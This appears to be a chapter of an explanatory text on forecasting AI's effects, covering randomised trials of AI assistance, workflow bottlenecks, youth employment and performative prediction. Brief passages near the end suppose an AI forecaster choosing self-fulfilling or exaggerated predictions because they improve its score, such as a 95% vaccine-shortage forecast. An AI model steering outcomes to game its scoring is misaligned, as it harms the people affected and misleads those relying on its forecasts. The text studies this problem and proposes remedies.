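Even a perfect forecast of dangerous replies wouldn't tell the hospital's director whether her patients will be better off with the assistant. That question is about an effect, meaning the difference between what happens to people who have the assistant and what would have happened to the same people without it. If Y(1) is a patient's outcome with access and Y(0) the outcome without it, the average effect is

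E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)].

An assistant's effect is the difference between how well users do with it and how well they would have done without it. The assistant's ability is only one influence on the first and doesn't affect the second. Suppose an assistant picks the right level of care in 90% of test cases, but patients who use it choose the right level only 60% of the time because they omit symptoms. If they would also have managed 60% with a search engine, the effect is zero. A new model that scored 95% would still have no effect if patients kept omitting the same symptoms.

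### Chatbots for patients and doctors

The trial by Bean and colleagues had 1,298 participants, including a control group, so it can be used to estimate an effect as well as a success rate. According to *Exploring patient trust in clinical advice from AI-driven LLMs like ChatGPT*, people with a chatbot were no better than the control group at deciding where to seek care, and they were worse at naming relevant conditions. A forecaster who relied on the models' own scores would have got the direction of the second effect wrong. However, the participants were deciding about written scenarios, and people with real symptoms may question a chatbot differently.

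Medical training doesn't reliably close the gap. The same paper describes a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues with 50 physicians, in which access to a language model did not significantly improve diagnostic reasoning, even though the model did well on its own. A trial this small could easily miss a modest improvement.

### Experienced software developers

METR's first trial with programmers is unusual because several groups forecast the result beforehand. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 open-source developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The projects averaged more than a million lines of code. Each developer listed real tasks and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether the developer could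 use AI for that task. The developers completed 246 tasks of about two hours each. When they could use AI, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

| Source | Change in time per task with AI |
|---|---|
| Developers' forecast | 24% less |
| Forecast by 34 economics experts | 39% less |
| Forecast by 54 machine learning experts | 38% less |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | 20% less |
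| Measured | 19% more (95% interval: 2% to 39% more) |

All three groups got the direction wrong on average, and the developers still had it wrong after finishing the work. Yet the developers were quite good at predicting which tasks would take longest. Their forecasts had a correlation of 0.64 with the actual times for tasks done with AI, and 0.59 for tasks done without it. One likely reason they did better at this is that developers often find out how long a task takes, but they never see the same task done both with and without AI.

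Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five: the developers expected too much of AI, they knew their projects very well, the projects were large and complex, the AI was unreliable, and it lacked unwritten knowledge about the code. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. The trial was too small to test these explanations separately, but together they imply that AI should help more in small, new or unfamiliar projects.

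### When people refuse to work without AI

In August 2025, METR began a second trial with ten of the original developers and 47 new developers, using newer tools (METR, 2026). AI reduced the time per task by an estimated 18% for the returning developers (interval: 38% less to 9% more) and 4% for the new ones (interval: 15% less to 9% more). METR thinks AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but it regards these data as very weak evidence of how much more.

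Some developers wouldn't take part in the trial if they had to do half their work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those who did take part held back some tasks for the same reason. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take her ten hours without AI. AI makes no difference to six of them and halves the time for the other four, so it would save her 20 hours in 100. If she submits only the six that AI doesn't speed up, the researchers will find no saving, however carefully they randomise.

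METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made recruitment harder. But a participant in the first trial writes in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts* that he also held back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk having to do without AI. The 19% slowdown therefore applies to the tasks developers were willing to submit, and AI may have done better on the rest of their work.

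Asking developers how much time they save avoids this selection of tasks, and METR did so in a survey published in May 2026. METR acknowledges that people have difficulty answering such questions accurately. In the first trial, developers believed they had saved 20% of their time when they had lost 19%.

### Novices in a biology laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether language models help beginners with laboratory work that someone could misuse. They randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading language models. Over eight weeks, participants had 39 four-hour sessions to attempt five tasks that together model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. The main outcome was completing the three core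 tasks.

Four of the 77 people with language models succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter or multiplying it by about two and a half.

Before the trial, subject experts and superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting) had predicted success rates of 27% with language models and 12% without. Hong and colleagues had chosen the trial's size by assuming rates of 40.4% and 18.8%. A rate of 27% would have meant about 21 successes in the group with AI, so that forecast was far too high. The forecasts also implied that AI would multiply the success rate by 2.25, which the trial did not refute because that ratio is inside the interval. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting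 a doubling of the odds.

Other measurements point to a modest benefit. In growing cells, one of the core tasks, 68.8% of people with language models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without (p = 0.059). People with language models were also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. In an analysis devised after the trial, Hong and colleagues combined the tasks and estimated that AI multiplies success on a typical task by 1.4, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

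The benefit was much clearer on computer-based tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that access to language models raised novices' accuracy on biology problems from about 5% to over 17%. The paper describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio, and accuracy with the models was about 3.4 times as high as without them. In the laboratory, people had to handle equipment and judge whether cells looked healthy, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate, because models and people's skill with them have both been changing since mid-2025.

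### What randomisation settles

When chance decides who gets AI, access has no systematic connection with people's prior characteristics, measured or not. If T is 1 for people with access and 0 for the rest, then

E[Y|T = 1] − E[Y|T = 0] = E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)].

The left side is a difference that researchers can observe, and the right side is the effect. The two are equal on average over many possible assignments. In a single trial, chance may still put more of the talented people in one group, and the interval around the estimate allows for that.

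*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) proposes 33 guidelines under five headings, but acknowledges that nobody has yet tested whether following them improves research.

One heading is internal validity, or whether access to AI caused the difference. People in the control group may use AI anyway. In Hong and colleagues' trial, four of the 76 people in that group said they occasionally had, though leaving them out did not change the conclusions. The treatment can also change during a trial. Participants in the same study gained access to GPT-5 on day 28 and Claude Opus 4.1 on day 35, so the result doesn't describe any one model.

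A measure has construct validity if it captures what people care about. Time per task is a poor measure of a developer's value if AI leads her to write better documentation or choose different tasks, as some participants told METR it did. A result has external validity if it holds in other settings, and establishing this may require reweighting the data and evidence about how the settings differ.

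The guidelines also recommend requiring a p-value below 0.005, instead of the usual 0.05, for new claims about AI's effects. The interval for METR's first trial, from 2% to 39% more time, corresponds to a p-value of about 0.03, so the slowdown is only suggestive by this standard. The final heading, transparency, covers whether others can check and repeat the work.

The guidelines include a sentence template for results to discourage exaggeration. Applied to METR's trial, it gives something like this: among 16 experienced developers working on large projects they knew well, permission to use the AI tools of early 2025 increased time per task by an estimated 19% compared with working without them, and applying this result to other developers or tools requires further evidence. Summarizing the trial as "AI slows programmers down" omits the size of the effect, the developers, projects and tools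 studied, and the need for further evidence.

A trial's result can also differ from the effect of giving everyone the assistant when people compete for the same resource. Suppose the hospital gives the assistant to 100 of its 1,000 waiting patients, chosen at random, and they get appointments three days sooner because the assistant checks the calendar for cancellations all night. If all 1,000 had it, the number of appointments and the average wait would stay the same. The trial would have measured a real advantage over other patients that disappears when everyone has the assistant. Randomising whole hospitals instead of patients would deal with this, though it would require many more people.

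### Bottlenecks

A company's output can also improve much less than its employees' speed at one task. Suppose coding takes 30% of the time in a software project, and the rest goes on deciding what to build, reviewing, testing and release. If coding becomes five times faster and nothing else changes, the project takes 0.7 + 0.3/5 = 0.76 of the original time. In general, if a share p of the work becomes s times faster, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

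1 / (1 − p + p/s).

In this example, the project would speed up by a factor of about 1.3. Even if coding took no time, the factor would be only 1/0.7, or about 1.4. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. It assumes the other steps take as long as before, which may be too optimistic. If checking the AI's code added another 10% of the original time, the project would speed up by a factor of less than 1.2.

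Demirer, Musolff and Yang's *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (2026) looked for this pattern among more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. It measured what happened after developers adopted three generations of AI tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone. The estimated effects of using all three were as follows.

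| Measure | Multiple of the level expected without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Commits, a measure of coding activity, rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues explain this with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between these inputs, which measures how easily one can replace the other, is 0.25. At zero, extra code would be useless without extra human effort.

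A simplified version with one stage and equal weights shows what 0.25 implies. If A is the amount of code coming in and H is human effort, both starting at 1, then

output = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3).

When A rises to 2.8 and H stays at 1, output rises by 24%. An unlimited supply of code would raise it by only 26%. If the inputs were easier to substitute, with an elasticity of 1, the same rise in A would increase output by 67%. A forecaster who knew how much faster coding had become would therefore also need to know how well code can replace people's effort at the later stages.

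Developers in this study chose when to adopt AI. Demirer and colleagues compared each adopter with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, because many apparent non-users in the same year might have been using AI privately. Other changes during that year could therefore have affected the comparison. In support of their results, they report that adopters had not been pulling ahead of the comparison developers before they adopted AI, and that they ran the same analysis on coding tools without AI as a check.

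More software doesn't necessarily lead to more use of software. Demirer and colleagues also examined four app marketplaces and found a moderate increase in new apps overall, but no increase in total use of new apps during their first three months. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need longer to find them, and the data cannot show which.

### A company that tried to double its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a software company told its engineers to use AI to double their completed pull requests per person within twelve months. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Active developers completed an average of 21.2 pull requests a month before the target was set and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many.

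It is less certain how much of this AI caused. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI with that of coworkers in the same months, and their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46. Two other methods, which compared adopters only with coworkers who had not yet adopted AI, gave factors of about 1.14 and 1.18, and the second was not statistically significant. The company was keen on AI and put no limit on spending, so He and colleagues describe their results as an upper bound rather than an industry average.

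Code review became the bottleneck because the number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times. If a team can review 400 changes a week and receives 500, the backlog grows by 100 every week until the team hires reviewers, writes less code or reviews less carefully. This company turned mostly to automatic review. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with written comments from a person fell from about 39% to 21%.

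The bottleneck calculation would have been misleading here because it assumes that a company will keep doing every step. This company skipped some human review, so it produced more than its reviewers could have handled. That put quality at risk, and He and colleagues could measure the risk only roughly. The proportion of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, but that measure misses defects nobody has noticed and code that will be hard to maintain.

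The study also bears on the forecast from METR's first trial that AI would help more in newer projects. Adopting AI raised output by about 44% in codebases created since 2022. The estimate for older ones was 12%, which could be due to chance. The newer projects also used more modern technology, so age may not be the reason for the difference. Still, the difference is in the direction the proposed mechanism implied, at a different company using different tools.

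### Young workers in exposed jobs

Researchers can't randomly assign AI use across an economy, so forecasts about employment rest on weaker comparisons. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used American payroll records up to June 2026 to compare occupations that are more and less exposed to AI. They found no evidence of widespread job losses. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the exposed occupations was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment among their less exposed peers. This gap has widened since August 2025, and there is no comparable gap among experienced workers.

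The 19% is a relative figure, so it doesn't mean that AI has eliminated 19% of these jobs. Suppose 1,000 young people work in an exposed occupation and 1,000 in another. If 50 of them move from the first to the second, the exposed occupation will employ 950 and the other 1,050, a gap of 9.5%, although nobody has lost work. Multiplying the gap by the number of young workers would therefore give a bad forecast of unemployment.

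#### The remote-work explanation

*The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) argues that it is too early to blame AI for the decline in junior hiring, because the same occupations also shifted towards remote work. Jobs that people can do with a language model tend to be jobs they can do from home, and employers may be less willing to hire beginners whom they have to train remotely. Lambert and Schindler studied 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia from 2017 to 2025. When they estimated both effects together, remote work still predicted the decline, but the estimate for AI shrank sharply and they often could not distinguish it from zero.

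The essay *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* reports a correlation of 0.77 between occupations' exposure to AI and their exposure to remote work. This is high enough that an effect of either one could be mistaken for an effect of the other. Suppose that AI has no effect and that remote work reduces junior hiring by 10% for each step on a scale of exposure. If both exposure scales have the same spread, the omitted-variable formula implies that a comparison of occupations by AI exposure alone would still show a fall of 7.7% per step.

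Estimating both effects together removes this error only if the measures are accurate. Suppose instead that AI is the sole cause, but a fifth of the variation in its exposure scores is random error, while the scores for remote work are exact. With the same correlation of 0.77, the joint estimate of AI's effect would be only half its true size. Remote work, which has no effect here, would appear to have one three quarters as large as the estimate for AI. About 40% of the variation in AI's scores would have to be error for its estimated effect to fall to zero. That is a lot, and Lambert and Schindler got similar results with other measures of exposure, but those measures could share some of the same errors.

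They also checked their result with data on which employers had actually adopted remote work. An equally good test of the AI explanation would need data on which employers use AI, and for what. The University of Warwick's *New research shows that remote work, not AI, is linked to declining early-career hiring* calls for such data so that researchers can separate the two causes, which makes "not AI" in its headline premature.

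#### Evidence from timing

Junior workers' share of new hires was already about 5 percentage points below its 2019 level when ChatGPT came out in November 2022, according to the essay on Lambert and Schindler's paper, so ChatGPT can't have caused that part of the decline. Fortune (2026) reports Federal Reserve research that traced the whole rise in relative youth unemployment to occupations that people can do remotely, while hiring for physical jobs had mostly returned to normal. Those occupations are also the ones most exposed to AI, so this finding alone can't separate the effects of AI from those of remote work.

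The timing of more recent changes gives some support to the view that AI is a cause. Remote work spread suddenly in 2020, which alone does not readily explain why the gap found by Brynjolfsson and colleagues was still widening in 2026, although the effects of poor training may build up slowly. The studies also measure different things. Brynjolfsson and colleagues count people in work, while Lambert and Schindler count new hires and job advertisements, and their data end in 2025.

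Interest rates are another possible cause because they rose sharply in 2022. The economists who found the 19% gap reply in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026) that higher rates affect employment in general, but that existing evidence doesn't make them a good explanation for a decline concentrated among beginners. The causes may also not be separate. If remote work led companies to divide jobs into written tasks that AI could then take over, the decline would depend on both remote work and AI, and it would be impossible to calculate what percentage each had caused.

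### Forecasts of direction, size and timing

Suppose the hospital employs 20 programmers and is about to give them coding agents. The evidence supports a forecast that they will produce more code, and that the number of finished improvements to the hospital's software will grow by a smaller percentage. A forecast that every programmer will work faster is much riskier, particularly for those who have maintained the same system for years.

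The director has less evidence about the size of the effect. She shouldn't expect her team to double its output, because the company that did so had unusually favourable conditions and measured output in pull requests. The bottleneck formula is a better starting point, since her staff can record how they spend their time for a month. If coding takes 30% of it and the other steps stay the same, she can rule out a project speed-up greater than about 1.4 times without knowing how good the agents are. The forecasts made before the trials by METR and by Hong and colleagues also give her reason not to rely on expert opinion about size.

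Timing is even harder to forecast. In He and colleagues' study, output rose by about 12% when a developer first used AI and doubled after about nine months, so a trial lasting a few weeks could miss most of the gain. But the models also improved during those months. When He and colleagues tried to measure the effects of three model releases, they found as large a jump at a made-up release date in August 2025 as at the real dates. They could not tell how much of the gain came from practice and how much from better models or other changes at the company. A hospital that starts with today's agents might therefore improve faster than that company did, or reach its limit sooner.

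A forecaster can expect the gap for young workers in exposed occupations to persist over the next few months without knowing its cause, because it has lasted for some time and neither AI nor remote work is about to disappear. But predicting the effect of a policy requires knowing the cause. Bringing new recruits back to the office should narrow the gap if remote work is the cause, but do little if AI is. Large employers could test this by randomly choosing which teams return to the office, leaving everyone's access to AI unchanged, and comparing how many beginners the two groups hire over the following year.

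## Forecasts when people and systems respond

An employer who reads a forecast that firms will hire fewer beginners may decide to hire fewer too, and students who read it may train for other work. Both reactions change the number the forecaster was trying to predict.

AI systems are subject to three kinds of feedback. First, a forecast can change people's behaviour. If the hospital announces that its nurses' telephone line will be quiet on Sunday evening, more patients will ring then. Second, a deployed system can change its own future inputs. If the assistant always asks when the symptoms began, returning patients will start to include the date, so next year's messages will differ from this year's. Third, people can deliberately change their behaviour to exploit or avoid the system. Once patients discover that mentioning "chest pain" gets them a same-day appointment, some with a sore shoulder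 will mention it. Keeping a forecast secret prevents only the first kind of feedback, because people can still learn how the assistant works.

### Predictions that move their own target

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative if using it changes the outcome it is meant to predict. For example, a bank that expects a customer to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. The paper uses a "distribution map", D(θ), which gives the data distribution that would result from deploying a model with parameters θ, whereas developers usually assume that the distribution is fixed. The map stays the same over time, so deploying the same model twice produces the same distribution.

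Suppose the hospital opens an evening clinic and predicts each week's attendance. Managers set staffing by the prediction, and the assistant tells patients how short the waits will be, so a higher prediction attracts more patients. Average attendance is

10 + 0.5 × prediction.

If the staff first predict 0 patients, 10 come. They then predict 10 and get 15, predict 15 and get 17.5, and so on towards 20. When they predict 20, average attendance is 20, so they have no reason to change the prediction.

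If the coefficient is 1.2 instead of 0.5, attendance goes from 10 to 22, 36.4 and 53.7. Every prediction is too low, and the error grows by a fifth each week. The only prediction that would match the resulting attendance is −50, which is impossible. In practice, the growth would stop when the clinic was full. If it had room for 100 patients, the staff would eventually predict 100 correctly, but only because their predictions had filled the clinic.

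Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ / β.

Here ε is the most the data can shift per unit change in the model's parameters. The loss function measures the model's errors, and γ is its minimum curvature, which describes how sharply the loss rises as the parameters move away from their best values. The constant β limits how fast the slope of the loss can change. For the squared error of a single predicted number, γ and β are both 2, so retraining converges if ε is below 1. In the clinic, ε is the coefficient, so a coefficient of 0.5 satisfies the condition but 1.2 doesn't. Perdomo and colleagues also show that retraining can fail to converge if any one of their assumptions is dropped.

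When people respond strongly in the opposite direction to a prediction, repeatedly predicting the last result can make the errors grow. Suppose people avoid the telephone line when the hospital predicts many callers, so the number of calls is 220 − 1.2 × prediction. A prediction of 100 would be correct. But if staff start by predicting 90 and then always predict the last result, their next predictions will be 112, 85.6 and 117.3, each further from 100. If they move only halfway towards each new result, they go from 90 to 101 and then 99.9. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes a similar remedy for machine learning models, a penalty that slows retraining and prevents large jumps.

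### Stable models and optimal models

A model is performatively stable if it does at least as well as any other model on the data that its own deployment produces. It is performatively optimal if it has the lowest loss when each model is judged on the data that deploying that model would produce. Perdomo and colleagues show the difference with a coin whose bias depends on the forecast, and the same calculation applies to missed appointments.

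Suppose the hospital has two equal-sized groups of patients. Without predictions, 70% of one group and 30% of the other would attend their appointments. The hospital gives more convenient times to patients it expects to attend, so a group's attendance rises by 0.2 percentage points for each point its prediction is above 50%, and falls by the same amount for each point below. Predictions of 75% and 25% are stable, because exactly those shares then attend. Their expected Brier score is 0.1875.

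Predictions of 83.3% and 16.7% would score better. Attendance would be 76.7% and 23.3%, so both predictions would be wrong by almost 7 points, but the Brier score would fall to 0.183. Exaggerating makes each patient's behaviour slightly more certain, which lowers the score by more than the error raises it. A hospital that chose predictions only by their score would therefore choose false ones, and would harm the second group by making them less likely to attend.

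In their survey *Performative Prediction*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) distinguish learning, which fits a model to existing conditions, from steering, which pushes people towards behaviour that the model predicts better. The exaggerated predictions would score 0.194 on the records from the stable model, worse than 0.1875. They improve only after deployment. A developer therefore can't find the optimal model by testing every candidate on the same old data.

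Perdomo and colleagues prove that stable and optimal models have similar parameters when the response is weak and the loss function is sufficiently curved. However, a model with nearly optimal parameters can still perform badly. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which retraining converges to the worst possible model, even though ε satisfies the condition for convergence. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) extends the convergence result to any method that updates a model as data arrive and whose average loss approaches that of the best fixed model in hindsight. This makes stability easier to reach, but it doesn't guarantee that the stable model is a good one.

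### Deliberate adaptation

Perdomo and colleagues treat people's adaptation to a classifier as a special case of performative prediction. They simulated loan applicants using real credit data and an invented rule for how people respond. The applicants could change some of their recorded features, such as the number of open credit lines, but not others, such as age. Applicants changed a feature more if the bank's model gave it more weight, and less if it was harder to change. These changes didn't affect whether they would repay the loan.

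Suppose the hospital's assistant gives a same-day appointment to anyone who reports pain of at least 7 out of 10. Of 1,000 patients, 100 have pain that severe and another 200 have pain of 5 or 6. If half of those 200 report a 7, the number of same-day appointments doubles and only half go to the intended patients. Raising the threshold to 8 would help only until patients learned about it, and honest patients with pain of 7 would lose their appointments.

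*Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* (2025) explains that performative prediction relies on assumptions about how smoothly people's data respond to changes in a deployed system, while other approaches to modelling such behaviour start from what people want. Knowing what people want can suggest which features they will change. Smoothness is a reasonable assumption when thousands of loan applicants each make small adjustments, but not when an attacker posts a successful attack message online for others to copy.

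### Accurate predictions that harm patients

A medical prediction can stay accurate after deployment because doctors act on it in a way that makes it come true. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with radiotherapy for end-stage cancer. A hospital has been treating everyone, but wants to avoid inflicting side effects on patients who have little time left. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from the tumour's growth rate, and then treats only those with the better prognosis. Patients with fast-growing tumours have the worse prognosis, so they lose the treatment, even though fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy. Without it these patients die sooner, which keeps the model's predictions accurate.

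Suppose 100 patients have fast-growing tumours and 100 have slow-growing ones, and treatment raises survival from 30% to 50% in the first group but does not change it in the second.

| Policy | Survivors with slow-growing tumours | Survivors with fast-growing tumours | Total survivors | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | 80 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 130 of 200 | 0.66 |
| Treat only slow-growing tumours | 80 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 110 of 200 | 0.75 |

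AUC is a common measure of discrimination, or how well a model separates people who have an outcome from those who don't. Here it is the chance that a randomly chosen survivor has a higher predicted survival than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counted as half. Although 20 more patients die under the new policy, the AUC rises because the difference between the two groups has grown. Accuracy is how well predictions match what happened under the policy in use. The AUC doesn't measure the policy's benefit, which depends on what would have happened under a different policy.

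Conversely, a model that helps patients can have a lower AUC once doctors use it. Suppose 30 of 100 high-risk patients and 10 of 100 low-risk patients would have heart attacks, and doctors use a model to give the high-risk group a drug that halves their risk. This prevents 15 heart attacks, but the AUC falls from 0.66 to 0.56 because the two groups' risks are now closer. A hospital that monitored only the AUC might withdraw this useful model and keep the harmful one.

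Checking calibration would reveal the change in the radiotherapy example. A model is calibrated if, among patients for whom it predicts a 50% chance of survival, 50% survive. The model predicted a 50% chance for patients with fast-growing tumours, but only 30% now survive. If the hospital retrains the model on the new records, the model will predict 30% and doctors will continue to withhold treatment. The model will then be calibrated and stable, but the 20 extra deaths per 100 of these patients will continue.

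van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model can be calibrated on both the old data and the data after deployment only if it changed nobody's treatment, or changed it only where treatment has no effect. A useful model therefore has to make some of its original predictions wrong. Their results are proofs and simulations, not measurements from patients, and they assume a single yes-or-no feature and an earlier policy of treating everyone or no one. Within that setting the harm doesn't require unusual treatment effects, and in some of the harmful simulations the AUC rose by more than 0.1.

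### The argument from reactions

The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that economic forecasting was impossible with economic theory and statistics alone. As Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain, he thought that any forecast published with enough authority would cause economic activity that changed the outcome. He believed this problem affected predictions about society in general, but not predictions about nature.

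Robert Lucas made a related but narrower argument in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976). Economists had been using statistical models to compare government policies, and some of these models implied that a country could have permanently lower unemployment by accepting more inflation. Lucas objected that the equations in such models summarise people's decisions, which depend on their expectations. A new policy changes those expectations, and so changes the equations that economists were using to predict its effects.

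One of his examples is household spending. In the theory he discusses, people spend a share k of their permanent income, the steady amount they expect in the long run, and largely ignore temporary ups and downs. If permanent and temporary income vary independently, the relationship that an economist finds between spending and total income has the slope

k × Var(permanent) / (Var(permanent) + Var(temporary)).

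With k = 0.9 and equal variances, the slope is 0.45. An economist who used this slope to predict the effect of a permanent £100 tax cut would expect £45 of extra spending. But people who knew the cut was permanent would spend an extra £90.

Lucas accepted that these models forecast well over short periods. Forecasters kept adjusting them to correct recent errors, which worked because people's behaviour usually changed slowly. But he argued that this success gave no evidence about what a different policy would do. The hospital could make the mistake of relying on past accuracy when it changes the assistant. Suppose the assistant tells 5% of patients to go to the emergency department, and 90% of those go. If the hospital made the assistant more cautious, so that it told 10% to go, the hospital would predict twice as many visits based on the old 90% rate. But if patients learned to take the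 advice less seriously and only 60% went, visits would rise by just a third.

### The fixed-point reply

In *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954), Grunberg and Modigliani responded to the claim that public forecasts cannot be correct because people react to them. They asked whether a forecaster could allow for the reaction in advance and publish a figure that would still come true. Herbert Simon published a similar argument about election forecasts in the same year.

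Let R(p) be the outcome that follows when the forecaster publishes p, with both measured on a scale from 0 to 1. A correct forecast is a fixed point, where R(p) = p. At p = 0, R(p) can't be below p, and at p = 1 it can't be above p. If R is continuous (has no jumps), R(p) must therefore equal p for at least one p from 0 to 1. For the clinic with a coefficient of 0.5, the correct forecast is 20 patients.

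The proof shows that a public forecast can be correct even when people react to it, but it doesn't show how to find such a forecast. Palacio-Vera (2023) points out in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* that the forecaster has to know R, including how much people will believe the forecast. If managers and patients responded only half as strongly as the clinic's staff assumed, attendance would be 10 + 0.25 × prediction. A prediction of 20 would then produce 15 patients, and the correct prediction would be 13.3. Grunberg and Modigliani also assumed that the forecaster could correctly predict what would happen if the forecast were kept private.

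#### Uncertain reactions

A forecaster who is unsure how strongly a forecast will affect the outcome may do best to publish a biased one. *Forecasting with Feedback* (2023) studies forecasts that a policymaker uses to influence the outcome, and finds that they are generally biased because of a trade-off between bias and variance. Suppose the clinic's coefficient is equally likely to be 0.3 or 0.7. A prediction of 20 would be right on average, but a higher prediction makes attendance depend more on the unknown coefficient. The prediction with the smallest expected squared error is 17.2, although average attendance would then be 18.6. Someone checking the record would find the forecasts too low on average and might wrongly conclude that the forecaster was careless.

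#### Jumps

The proof also fails if R has a jump, which is common when people act on a threshold. Suppose a nurse calls every patient whose predicted chance of missing an appointment is above 50%, and one patient has a 60% chance of missing it without a call and a 30% chance with one. No prediction for this patient is correct, because any prediction above 50% leads to a call, which lowers the chance to 30%, and any prediction of 50% or below leads to no call, which leaves the chance at 60%.

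*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) shows that a forecaster can handle jumps by choosing predictions partly at random. Across many such patients, the hospital could predict 50% two thirds of the time and slightly more than 50% otherwise. The average prediction and the average outcome would then both be about 50%. Perdomo proves that forecasters can efficiently learn predictions that pass much stricter checks of this kind, provided outcomes are bounded and the predictions don't change the recorded features.

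But passing those checks doesn't make the predictions informative. In Perdomo's example, an event's true chance is one percentage point above the prediction if the prediction is 50% or less, and one point below it otherwise. Randomly alternating between 50% and a slightly higher figure gives predictions that are right on average, with a squared error of about 0.25. Always predicting 0% would be one point too low every time, but would have a squared error of only 0.01. In the nurse's case, a simpler solution than randomising is for the hospital to give her two conditional forecasts, 60% without a call and 30% with one. Both will be correct whatever she does.

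#### Several correct forecasts

There may also be more than one fixed point. Palacio-Vera distinguishes "trackers", who do what they expect most others to do, from "hermits", who do the opposite. Savers in a bank run are trackers, and drivers avoiding a traffic jam are hermits. If everyone is a tracker and believes the forecast, even a forecast with no basis can come true because people act on it.

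Suppose the hospital's patients hurry to get vaccinated when they expect a shortage, so that forecasts of a 30% and a 95% chance of a shortage would both be correct. An AI forecaster trained to minimise its expected Brier score would have a reason to choose 95%, because its expected score would be 0.05 instead of 0.21. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) suggests training forecasters as if their predictions did not affect the outcome's probability. The forecaster then has no incentive to prefer one correct forecast over the other, and which one it reaches depends on things such as its starting point. This removes a reason to cause a shortage, but the forecaster could still end up at 95%.

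Economists have found further limits on public forecasts. According to Palacio-Vera, Kurt Rothschild showed in 1964 that the market price of a farm product may never settle if public forecasts of it are imperfect. In *On the predictability of economic events* (1980), Jordan found that a statistically correct public forecast may not exist, even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data.

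### What a staged release can reveal

A staged release gives a system to a growing share of users while the developer watches what happens. It can provide evidence about the response function that Grunberg and Modigliani assumed forecasters would know. The clinic's staff could predict 10 in some randomly chosen weeks and 20 in others. If attendance averaged 15 when they predicted 10 and 20 when they predicted 20, and the relationship was a straight line, they could work out that the coefficient was 0.5 and the correct prediction was 20.

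Staging also lets evaluators compare people who have the system with people who don't. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend randomly choosing which caregivers get access to a prediction model and comparing their patients' outcomes. If evaluators only compared outcomes before and after the release, they could mistake the effects of other changes for the model's. In the radiotherapy example, survival would be about 55% with the model and 65% without it, so a large enough trial would detect the harm that the AUC did not show.

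Some effects appear only at full scale. Suppose the clinic's coefficient is 1.2 when every patient can use the assistant, and is proportional to the share who can. At a share of 10%, the coefficient is 0.12 and predictions quickly settle at about 11. They stop converging once the share reaches 83%. Staff who measured the coefficient at 10%, 30% and 60% could predict this, but only if it stayed proportional at higher shares. It might not, since an emergency department may absorb 20 extra patients a week without delay but develop long queues with 200.

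Spillovers from users to non-users can also distort the comparison. If patients with the assistant tell their neighbours which words bring an early appointment, people without it will change their behaviour too. Suppose exaggerated reports rise by 8 percentage points among users and by 3 points among their neighbours. The measured difference would be 5 points, which understates the effect on users. The hospital could reduce this problem by randomising whole towns, and measure the spillover by giving access to different shares of patients in different towns.

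A rollout stage must be long enough, as well as large enough, to reveal slow adaptation. If a tenth of the patients who haven't yet learned to exploit the assistant do so each month, a two-month stage will show only 19% of the eventual change, while a year will show 72%. At the software company that He and colleagues studied, most of the rise in output came months after developers first used AI, so an early stage would have missed it. Better models may explain part of the rise.

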